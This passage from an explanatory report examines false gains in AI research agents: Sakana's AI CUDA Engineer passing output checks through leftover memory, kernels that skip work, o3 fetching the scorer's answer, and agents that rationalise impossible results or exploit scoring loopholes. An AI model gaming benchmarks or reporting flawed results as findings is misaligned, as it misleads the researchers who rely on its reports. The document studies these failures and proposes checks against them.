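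The paper did contain one suspicious score. In an additional experiment, the system gave the network an attention mechanism, which lets it focus on particular parts of the input. Its accuracy rose to 100%, compared with about 84% for the basic network. The system neither flagged the perfect score nor presented it as a success. It wrote in the caption that the two networks performed similarly, which contradicted its own plot. Yamada and colleagues thought the main text's conclusion had strongly influenced the caption.

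Yamada and colleagues reran this experiment. With the original digits, the attention network again scored 100% and the basic network 85%. With the numbers 10 to 19, the networks scored 56% and 0%. The team concluded that the original task had been too easy. Their test does not rule out that overlap between the training and test sets also raised the scores, because ten numbers still allow only 100 expressions per operator, and most test rows would again have had copies in a training set of 1,000. The team could have separated the two explanations by removing the training expressions from the test set and scoring the networks again.

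### Who checked the paper

The three workshop reviewers assessed the manuscript and asked for a better justification of the penalty, other types of network and other tasks. Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues had permission to publish mentions the overlap. The manuscript gave the sizes of both sets and examples such as "7*2", so a reader could have suspected that there were too few possible expressions. But the manuscript was vague about how long the expressions were, so the reader would have needed the code to confirm this.

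The AI-generated paper passed the reviewers' scoring but never received a final decision under the normal procedure. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the workshop organisers skipped the meta-review, the last step at which they could have rejected this one.

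The team that built the system found the overlap by reading its code. Sakana AI's first announcement mentioned a code review but not the overlap, which Yamada and colleagues reported in the later technical report. They warned that it could significantly affect the reliability of the results. They still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, though not for the main conference.

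In March 2026, *Nature* published an article on the project by Lu and colleagues. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) presented the work as a step towards communities of AI researchers. When Sakana AI announced the article, it repeated the three review scores and listed weak methodological rigour among the system's limitations. It did not mention the overlap or report a corrected experiment, so the announcement gives no reason to revise the findings of the 2025 code review.

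The announcement describes an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, about as well as human reviewers. This figure measures agreement with people who read manuscripts. The workshop's reviewers gave good scores to a paper with a contaminated test set, so an automated reviewer could agree with them perfectly and still miss the leak.

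## Metric bugs: GPU speed-ups that could not be real

Research agents also write code meant to run faster, and are then scored on running time instead of accuracy. Some false gains should be easier to recognise here, because the hardware limits how fast any correct program can run. But in February 2025, a company published extreme speed-ups that came partly from a metric bug.

### How a benchmark scores a kernel

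Most machine learning runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers use the kernels that come with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A custom kernel can be faster, for instance because it merges several steps and moves less data, but few people can write good ones. Custom kernels are usually written in CUDA, the chipmaker NVIDIA's programming system.

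KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, contains 250 such tasks. Each task supplies a working PyTorch program, the reference, and asks for a kernel that does the same job faster. The benchmark gives both programs the same random inputs and compares their outputs number by number, allowing small differences for rounding. It then runs each program repeatedly, records the time on the GPU before and after each run, and calculates

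speed-up = reference time ÷ kernel time.

The speed-up counts only if the outputs match. A false gain can arise if the output check accepts wrong answers, the timing leaves out part of the work, or the reference is needlessly slow. The first two faults are metric bugs, and the third is a broken baseline.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist-v2, announced a system that wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of only 1.52 times on those tasks. It also reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few operations. Sakana released over 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

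Outside readers soon tested some of Sakana's kernels. Sakana had advertised one kernel as 150 times faster than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported on X that a corrected version was about three times slower.

According to Clark, in *Import AI 401*, an X user who examined the kernels noticed that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. PyTorch can reuse a freed block of GPU memory without erasing it. If the reference runs first, its correct answer may remain in such a block. If PyTorch then assigns that block to the new kernel's output and the kernel writes nothing, the block still contains the reference's answer, and the output check compares that answer with itself. The kernel passes, and it finishes almost instantly because it has computed nothing.

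Sakana admitted the fault and apologised. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100% (100% means twice as fast), according to a Nikkei Asia report listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

The company had reasons to doubt the result before publishing it. The supposedly 150-times-faster kernel was short, simple code, yet it appeared to beat NVIDIA's heavily optimised matrix library, which Beyer considered impossible. The evaluation had also timed the kernel twice, with very different results. Two timings of the same program on the same input should roughly agree, so at least one was wrong.

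Sakana had seen this kind of error before. Halfacree (2025) writes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had discarded some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. That should have raised the prior odds of an error in the remaining results.

Beyer found the fault by pasting the code into OpenAI's o3-mini and asking what was wrong with it. The model identified the problem in 11 seconds. The question told it that there was a problem, so this doesn't show that the model would have suspected one unprompted. But Sakana's system used o3-mini, among other models, to write kernels, so it already included a model that could find this fault when asked.

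### How the search spread false results

The AI CUDA Engineer improved its kernels by a process modelled on evolution. In each round, several language models proposed new kernels, and the system tested them and kept those that passed the output check. It then showed the models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompted them to write better ones. It also stored successful kernels in an archive and retrieved them as examples for related tasks.

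A kernel that passed without doing the work would rank as the fastest. The search would then show it to the models as the best example to learn from, first for the same task and possibly for others. The published search procedure has no step that flags extreme scores as suspect.

Searching through many kernels also makes a rare fault likely to produce the top result. Suppose 1% of proposed kernels pass the check without doing the computation. Among 100 independent proposals, the chance of at least one such kernel is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it would outrank every kernel that does the computation. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as it did when a simple program selected leaking features in the hospital task.

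### Turning a hardware limit into a test

The benchmark's developers later published guidance on ruling out impossible results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing a kernel's time with the shortest time the chip would allow:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations ÷ peak calculations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move to or from its main memory each second. The formula takes the larger value because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the limit.

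The lab's example is multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 137 billion calculations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the calculations need at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. Any kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds has therefore skipped work or done work that the timer missed. Real kernels never use the chip perfectly, so the lab advises checking even a time that only just reaches the limit.

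For many operations, moving the data takes longer than the calculations. One of them is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A KernelBench task applies it to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, about 1.61 billion in total. At two bytes per number, the kernel must read 3.22 gigabytes and write 3.22 gigabytes. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, used GPUs that achieve about 1.5 terabytes per second in practice, so the job should take at least

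6.44 gigabytes ÷ 1.5 terabytes per second ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

The advertised peak is about 2 terabytes per second, which would lower this to 3.2 milliseconds.

One model-written kernel for this task scored a speed-up of 283. For that to be real, the reference would have had to take at least 283 × 4.3 milliseconds, or about 1.2 seconds, for a job that the memory can handle in a few milliseconds. Agarwal and colleagues investigated only because the figure was physically impossible, and they found that the kernel had written 0.3% of its output. If run time is proportional to the output written, such a kernel should appear about 330 times as fast, which is close to the score.

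In the odds formula, a result beyond the hardware limit makes P(gain | no error) almost zero, so an error is nearly certain even if errors are rare. This holds only if the limit is based on the work that the task requires, which can be much less than the work the reference does. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its main diagonal. The reference does the full multiplication, which takes about 2*n*³ calculations for matrices with *n* rows and columns. A kernel can get the same answer with *n*² calculations by multiplying each row by a single number.

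*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 64-fold speed-up from this shortcut. A limit on possible speed-ups could wrongly rule this one out if it were based on the calculations the reference performs. The shortcut gives the correct answer, but the reference is a weak baseline, so the speed-up is weak evidence of skill in writing kernels. Sakana had advertised a roughly 57-fold speed-up on the same operation, so some of its extreme figures may have come from this shortcut rather than the memory fault.

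### What later systems do about implausible speed-ups

Li and colleagues trained a language model to write GPU kernels by rewarding it for the kernels' speed. In an early version, 82 of 250 kernels (33%) ran work in a separate GPU queue that the timer did not monitor. The reported overall speed-up was 18x, although the kernels were no faster than before. The team changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish.

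Li and colleagues also added further checks for large gains. After a sudden jump in reward, a second model, DeepSeek-R1, examines the code for exploits. It identified them more than 60% of the time, but they do not report how often it raised false alarms. If a speed-up is greater than 3x, or more than twice the previous best, the system times the kernel again on another GPU of the same type and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This second run can catch random disturbances in the timing, but it would not catch most metric bugs, because they would inflate the score on both GPUs.

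In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's researchers revised their own evaluation. They excluded more than 80 of 200 KernelBench tasks, mostly because the reference implementation did unnecessary work. Their average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49. In one excluded task, a kernel achieved a speed-up of 124 because the final steps applied softmax to a single number. The result is always 1, so the kernel could ignore its input and still be correct. Output checks cannot detect this fault because it is in the task itself.

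Two teams at NVIDIA built the hardware limit into their evaluations. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reviews both the kernel and the calculated limit when a time falls below that limit. The limit can be wrong because it is calculated only from the size of the data, and a kernel may legitimately save work when values repeat. The evaluation also clears the GPU's fast memory before each timed run, copies the inputs to new addresses and has a language model inspect the code. It flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for exploiting the scoring instead of producing a faster kernel.

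The second team's paper, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), rejected any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. This test caught few kernels, because most of those that skipped work were still not fast enough to break the limit. A language model given the code and a description of the required work caught many more. The team also found that once an agent had discovered a shortcut, its later attempts tended to repeat it, a pattern that Sakana's search would encourage.

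Warnings in the prompt did not reliably reduce gaming. Hari and colleagues repeated four experiments with GPT-5-mini, adding an instruction not to game the benchmark. The number of attempts flagged for gaming fell in two experiments, from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19, but rose in the other two, from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models with a fairer baseline and hidden inputs. One GPT-5.5 kernel scored 374 on ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. If an input had the same dimensions as the test input, the kernel returned it unchanged. Reversing the sign of the inputs exposed the shortcut.

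Changing the baseline affected the average speed-up more. Zhang and colleagues turned on PyTorch's faster arithmetic mode, which users can enable with one setting. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell below 1, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

| Study | Correction | Average speed-up before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, follow-up | Excluded faulty tasks | 3.13 | 1.49 |
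| Hari and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Rejected kernels that skipped work or only called PyTorch | 5.34 | 2.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Faster baseline and hidden inputs | 1.43 | 0.88 |

The first row compares averages over different sets of tasks, so not all of the drop comes from false gains. None of the uncorrected averages looks impossible, even though they include some individual scores that were impossible.

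### Wrong kernels with believable speed-ups

Agarwal and colleagues believed another false result for two days because the kernel was only 1.741 times as fast as the baseline. It also computed softmax, but over blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The kernel still wrote its full output, so its speed was plausible.

The output check missed the error because it allowed an absolute difference of 0.01, while the correct values were around 0.0000025. Even an output of all zeros would have passed, as it would have on four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined. They suggest measuring the error relative to the size of the correct values, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties such as row sums. Measuring relative error or testing row sums would have exposed both softmax kernels, but checking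 how much of the output was written would have exposed only the one that scored 283.

Some exploits target the evaluation more directly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a kernel written by OpenAI's o3. The kernel found the answer the scoring program had already computed and returned it. A speed-up alone cannot show whether a model knowingly broke a rule or followed an incomplete objective.

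After applying their corrections, Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six. A manual review found that four exploited the test and two were legitimate. At least about 1% of the surviving kernels therefore exploited the test. The share could be higher, because the team reports manually reviewing only the kernels that both models flagged.

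Faulty measurements can also hide real gains. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors over 19 experiments, and two of these errors hid speed-ups. In one case, their own timing code let the GPU slow down between runs, and they retracted a sound result. They exposed four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel that they knew to be good through the whole pipeline.

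## What research agents do with surprising results of their own

Hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, but most research questions have no such limit to check a result against, so an agent that carries out a whole study has to notice by itself that a result looks wrong. It can then look for an error, invent a reason why the result makes sense, or mention the problem and report the result anyway. Studies of agents' complete logs and files give some idea of how often each happens.

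### 800 runs and an automated judge

Early accounts of research agents' failures covered only a few projects each. Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), for example, draws on four projects. Accounts like this can show that a failure happens but not how often it happens.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 runs in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks. Each task describes what a field believed and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's method and findings. In 70 tasks, the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to an answer. The other 30 set an explicit target, such as the best published score.

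Eight language models attempted every task once, each running in agent software. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and four Chinese models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. A run took 92 steps on average. At the end, the agent wrote a report and then had to review it.

Most of the tasks concern subjects such as glacier algae, dark matter and gut bacteria rather than machine learning, although agents often trained a predictive model or wrote a simulation to study them. The results therefore describe computational research in general, and the rates for machine-learning experiments alone may differ.

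Human experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 types. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 then judged every run by examining its code, logs, data and report, and could repeat calculations that looked doubtful. A model then matched the agent's findings to the 45 types.

Fei and colleagues compared the judge with three experts on 50 runs. Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53.

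The judge's instructions encouraged it to find fault, because they called for 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, with fewer allowed for very limited runs, and a program rejected analyses that listed too few. Even so, its precision of 85.4% and recall of 80.7% imply that it assigned about 5% fewer failure-type labels than the experts did. But the experts followed the same rubric, so both may have counted minor problems as failures. Fei and colleagues also refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs may be lower.

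### How often agents accepted doubtful results

Five of the 45 types are relevant here. *Absent scepticism* means the agent uncritically accepted the output of its tools or code. An *artifact reported as a finding* is a bug, a quirk of the code or random noise that the agent presented as a discovery. *Circular validation* means the agent used a test that its claim could hardly fail, for instance by testing it on data generated to fit the claim. The AI Scientist-v2's perfect scores on data it had generated itself would probably count. In the fourth type, the agent reviewed its own report only superficially. In the fifth, it found a severe flaw during the review but did not correct it.

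The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge considered each failure established.

| Model | Absent scepticism | Artifact as finding | Circular validation | Superficial review | Flaw found, not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 50 | 65 | 18 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 50 | 68 | 33 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 54 | 72 | 37 | 87 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 46 | 64 | 36 | 84 |
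| MiniMax M3 | 47 | 64 | 74 | 40 | 84 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 49 | 50 | 69 | 41 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 45 | 66 | 60 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41 | 60 | 74 | 54 | 60 |
| All | 39.4 | 52.4 | 69.0 | 39.9 | 82.5 |

Each model had 100 runs, so the 95% interval is about ±10 points for a figure near 50% and about ±5 points for the highest figure, 92%. GLM-5.2 showed absent scepticism clearly less often than Qwen3.7 Max or GPT-5 mini. It also did so less often than Claude Opus 4.8, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate of circular validation varied little between models.

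The 39.4% figure is the share of all runs that were labelled as having at least one lapse. The share of surprising results that agents accepted could be higher, because some runs had no surprising results, or lower, because a run produces many results and a single lapse is enough for the label.

Fei and colleagues warn that labels based on judging an agent's reasoning are less reliable than labels based on its files. The labels for absent scepticism and uncorrected flaws both depend on judging reasoning. Those for absent scepticism are probably the less reliable of the two, because the judge marked this failure as established in 315 runs and with reservations in another 201, compared with 660 and 31 for uncorrected flaws. Labels for artifacts reported as findings are probably more reliable, because an analyst can compare the claim with the code and data. Fei and colleagues did not publish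 the judge's agreement with experts for any single type of failure.

### Errors that agents explained as discoveries

The clearest example of an agent not doubting its own result involves one that was implausibly bad. MiniMax M3 was studying whether a battery's voltage reveals which part of the battery has aged. In its simulation, losing 1% of the active material in the negative electrode changed the voltage by only 0.049 millivolts. The agent calculated that the loss would become detectable only at 122%, which is more material than the electrode contains.

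A published study had already detected this kind of damage from the voltage. The agent got a different result because of a tenfold unit error, but it concluded that the study was too optimistic. It called its own result "a critical finding" and said that the voltage curve of graphite absorbed the change.

Correcting the error would raise the sensitivity to about 0.49 millivolts and lower the detection limit to about 12%. The agent reported sensitivities of 0.335 and 0.213 millivolts for the other two kinds of ageing. If the error affected only the one figure, the damage that the agent called undetectable was the easiest of the three to detect.

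The agent explained the graphite result after the fact. Its explanation sounds like physics and fits the number, but the agent did not test whether a mistake could account for the number instead. The conflict with a published result and the impossible 122% were both reasons to check the units first. An agent that explained a false machine-learning gain instead of checking it would miss the error in the same way.

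DeepSeek V4 Pro made a similar mistake with a method that predicts the time of day from gene activity. Its version predicted about 11.5 hours for every sample and was within two hours of the correct time in 16.7% of cases. That is the chance rate, since the window covers four of 24 hours. A constant prediction usually means that a program is broken, but the agent concluded that the original method relies on features of real biological data that its artificial data lacked.

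Agents also accepted results that looked too good to be true. GLM-5.2 had to learn the behaviour of a simple chaotic system from noisy observations. Its forecasts had an error of exactly 0, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. Zero error is impossible when learning from a limited number of noisy observations. The agent had copied the system's standard equations into its program, including the constant it was supposed to estimate from the data. It did estimate the constant, but the program used the standard value whenever the estimate came close to it. In its notes, the agent called this ordinary model identification. It knew what its program did, so it didn't accept the score for lack of information.

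Agreement with a published number can make a false result look more trustworthy. In another task, MiniMax M3 generated artificial electrical pulses, using one formula with different settings for each class, and added noise. It fitted the same formula to the noisy pulses before classifying them. Accuracy rose by 28.8 percentage points, from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain reported in the original paper. The agent took the match as confirmation. But its procedure was bound to work well on these pulses, because fitting the formula recovered the settings that defined the classes, so the result could not show that the method works on real signals. In the pizza-request example, an accurate forecast of an inflated score also removed the reason for suspicion.

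The software that directs an agent can accept implausible results just as readily. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent working on a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, or whether they rate the two equally. The contest uses log-loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and giving all three outcomes the same probability scores about 1.10. A score of 0 requires complete certainty and no mistakes, which is impossible here because human preferences vary.

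The agent's solution scored 0.0 because of a metric bug. Its code had stored the outcomes as text, while the scoring step expected the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The search program that chose which solution to develop next treated this one as the best, although the underlying model was unremarkable.

Agents had much less reason to suspect other bugs. When Qwen3.7 Max compared weather-forecasting models, it divided the total squared error by the wrong dimension of the data, 121 instead of 240. This multiplied every error by √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres for one model when the correct figure was about 26.9. Since the bug affected all the models equally, their ranking and the ratios between their errors stayed the same. Only a comparison with a published figure or a separate calculation would have exposed it.

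An agent can also suspect an error but blame the wrong cause. GLM-5.2 noticed that an image-restoration model took 73 seconds to process one image, about 1,500 times longer than it expected, and wrote that something was "deeply wrong". It decided that the model did not work properly on the new graphics chip and switched to a weaker model. The real cause was leftover processes that the agent had failed to shut down properly. The agent identified this cause elsewhere in its log but kept the weaker model.

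An agent can reach a correct result and still explain it wrongly. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses a position paper on agents that rediscovered known results in simulated physics. The agents reached the right answer but defended a wrong mechanism, which someone checking only the answers would not have noticed.

### A broken baseline that the agent diagnosed

In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent did suspect an error. It was forecasting how much power a building's heating and cooling would need, and it compared a simple, interpretable model with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It split the data by date and prepared them using only the training period, which avoids two common leaks.

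The simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's. But the LSTM had an R² of 0.076, barely better than always predicting the average, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical. The LSTM had learned very little, so beating it didn't show that the simple model was good.

In the review at the end of its report, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added the standard comparison its review asked for, a forecast that the next value will equal the last one, but did neither. The abstract still opened with the claim that error was 22.4% lower.

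In terms of the three-part formula for flagging errors, the battery agent failed to look. It never considered that its number might be wrong. Better knowledge of normal results, or an instruction to check the units, might have helped it. The forecasting agent looked and correctly diagnosed the error, but did not let it affect the main claim. More suspicion would have added little, because the agent needed a reason or an obligation to change the report.

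The warning in the forecasting report appears in the last section, so someone who read only the abstract would wrongly believe the gain was real. A warning placed that late is a weak way to flag a result, because the agent has already reported it as a finding.

Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry task. It calculated an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole between two mirror-image arrangements of a molecule, and exactly 0.00 in a control. In its review, it noted that its setup forced the control to be zero, so the contrast was partly circular. It also noted that individual results varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole and that one repetition had given the opposite sign. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion. An automatic scorer that compared this conclusion with the published one gave the run full marks.

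### What the rate of uncorrected flaws measures

The 82.5% figure partly reflects the agents' instructions. In the last stage, every agent had to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer, name the single weakest point and say what evidence would change the verdict. The instructions did not tell it to correct that weakness or rerun the experiment, but they did ask for an honestly hedged conclusion where the evidence was weak. An agent that named a severe flaw and stopped had therefore completed the review as requested, but it still went against the instructions if it left its headline claim unqualified.

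Because of this design, the figure also doesn't measure how often agents would criticise their work without being asked. They do seem able to find serious problems in their own studies, since they did so in at least 82.5% of runs. The share of identified flaws that agents went on to correct is unknown, because Fei and colleagues counted only the failures.

A low rate of uncorrected flaws is not necessarily good, because an agent that finds fewer flaws has fewer to leave uncorrected. Gemini 3.5 Flash left an identified flaw uncorrected in 60% of its runs, the lowest figure of the eight models, but 54% of its runs had a superficial review, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 reviewed its work more thoroughly but still left an identified flaw uncorrected in 84% of its runs.

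The judge found that the reviews also missed severe flaws in 62.8% of runs. These runs can overlap with the 82.5% because one report may contain several flaws. In one run, MiniMax M3 calculated that a study had a 23% chance of detecting a real effect. It had multiplied one quantity by six too many, and the usual formula gives about 8% to 14%. In its review, the model called the calculation the paper's strongest contribution and criticised a less important point that the report had already hedged.

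Sometimes an agent had all the facts it needed but did not connect them. In another forecasting comparison, MiniMax M3 reported an average error of 5.95% for a model based on decision trees, about an eighth of the 48.79% for an LSTM, and concluded that deep networks were unnecessary. As a comment in its code stated, the agent had given the tree model the values from one, three, 24 and 168 hours earlier but withheld them from the LSTM. Its later analysis showed that the value from one hour earlier was the most important input. The comparison therefore measured the benefit of having that input more than the difference between the two types of model.

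DeepSeek V4 Pro reported a 9.8-fold improvement in a system for finding objects in images. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a usable system would need well over 0.5. The agent acknowledged that both scores were low but described the ratio as the robust finding. When a baseline scores close to zero, a small absolute improvement produces a large ratio, so the agent should have taken the ratio as a reason to check whether the baseline worked at all.

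Fei and colleagues trace all these failures to the lack of what they call a metacognitive loop, in which a researcher checks a result, changes the work if the check fails and asks whether the method was sound. They attribute the problem to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations. But the shared instructions are another possible cause, and six of the eight combinations also used the same agent software. Fei and colleagues did not test whether different software, such as a program that rejects a report until the agent has dealt with its own objections, would solve the problem.

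### Evidence that agents gathered but did not use

An earlier study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), looked for similar failures in agents' written reasoning. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict properties of materials. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out the layout of a hidden circuit.

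The team used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of agent software. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then linked steps that depended on one another, so the researchers could search the resulting network for patterns. On 25 runs that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people's labels matched each other.

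| Pattern in the agent's reasoning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without a test for it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The low rate of revision is not entirely a failure, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. These figures do not separate such runs from those in which the evidence contradicted the agent. An agent might also use evidence without mentioning it.

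Agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks, such as training a model to predict materials' properties. They did so in 82% of runs, compared with 60% in the tasks that required hypotheses. Some of this may be harmless, since many outputs in a routine procedure only confirm that a step has finished. But an implausible validation score also appears as a routine output, and an agent that ignores such outputs is likely to miss it.

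Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success on the tasks. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the agent software for 1.5%, which supports the view that the model matters more than the software. But the estimate is for success rather than scepticism, and it covers only two simple kinds of software. Software that forced agents to act on contrary evidence might have a larger effect.

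All three models are older than most of those Fei and colleagues studied. The newer agents still showed a similar weakness, since the evidence against their claims was often in files they had produced themselves. The two studies' rates are not comparable, because one labelled steps in written reasoning and the other failures in complete projects.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) is closer to machine learning. It tested three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that experimental rigour was their greatest weakness. The agents often failed to plan and run experiments properly or to report them faithfully, and they fabricated some results. A fabricated result differs from a false gain because no experiment produced it, so the agent has no surprising measurement to question.

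Evidence from a developer's internal use is more anecdotal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, lists five examples of how Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers. In one, Mythos 5 reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough. In another, it said it had tested its work from start to finish when it had not. In a third, it concluded that it had found a security problem, based on a test it had not run.

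These three examples concern missing checks, so they don't show how the model reacts when it gets an odd result. Anthropic separately tests whether the model uncritically reports flawed results, as part of a group of diligence tests that also cover lazy investigation, overconfidence and honest summaries of code.

### Agents that questioned a measurement or reported a fault

The study by Fei and colleagues also contains an example of good practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had to train a model on ultrasound videos of the heart. In its first speed test, a training step took 14.67 seconds. The agent recognised that the chip was still preparing its programs and measured again, which gave 0.10 seconds. It then checked this favourable figure by repeating the measurement with real data, got 0.22 seconds per batch and roughly halved its estimate of the training speed.

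The agent had questioned both a surprisingly bad number and a good one. The run still failed, because the agent ended its session before training finished and submitted no predictions. Slow training would have stopped the agent from finishing its task, which gave it a practical reason to investigate that an inflated test score would not.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes agents that reported mistakes in the researcher's own code. The agents, part of a system Ganesan built, are based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and search for better solutions to problems in fields such as mathematics, quantum computing and astronomy. Two agents working on quantum circuits reported that the task's checking program crashed because Ganesan had left placeholders unfilled. Another noticed that two files in the benchmark were identical. An agent working on a geometry problem found that one of Ganesan's functions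 failed on a case that occurs in the best known solution. Ganesan notes that the team behind AIDE², a system for improving research agents, had also seen agents report faults instead of exploiting them.

These reports show that agents sometimes question material a person gives them. But the faults that they only reported either got in the way of their work or made little difference to it, so the agents lost nothing by reporting them. It is harder for an agent to report that a score is inflated when its goal is to raise that score.

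When a fault did allow a higher score, agents often used it. Ganesan counted four such incidents, usually within a single round of the search. One task was to build the smallest possible transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can add ten-digit numbers. The best legitimate design had five parameters. In the next session, an agent got down to one parameter in two and a half minutes by rewriting the other four as fixed constants in the code, which the program that counted parameters ignored. The agents mentioned this loophole in their final message, under the heading of review risks.

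In another task, agents searched data from the TESS space telescope for transits, the small dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. They submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, which came from glitches in the data. A planet cannot block more than 100% of a star's light, but the program that judged the claims had no rule against impossible depths until Ganesan added one. In a later round, an agent noted that single and double events offered extra credit and submitted 279 of them.

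In two of the four incidents, the agents had disclosed the exploit in writing before Ganesan found it in the scores. Like the forecasting agent with the broken baseline, they left an accurate warning but submitted the result anyway. Ganesan concludes that reading the agents' notebooks is an easy way to detect such problems. Reading them would not have helped with the battery study, because its author never suspected an error.

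One metric bug in Ganesan's system escaped every check. An agent had set up a task to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for 31 items is 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range the wrong way round. A network with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, while the record of 180 scored 0.455 and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

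Another agent, which audited the task, assumed that the scale ran in the intended direction and gave the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this did not match the recorded 0.455, but it did not find the cause. The two numbers add up to 1, as they would if someone had reversed a scale from 0 to 1. The error did not affect the outcome because no agent beat the record, but the system would have treated any improvement on the record as a worse result.

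These examples come from one researcher, one main model and a small number of sessions. They do not show how often agents report faults or exploit them, and Ganesan did not search the logs systematically for other incidents.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent raises its visible score without a matching improvement in the intended result. The team's system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code that controls a research agent and keeps a new version only if its solutions do better on private data that the agent never sees. The team measured reward hacking on GPU-kernel tasks that the system had not used to choose between versions.

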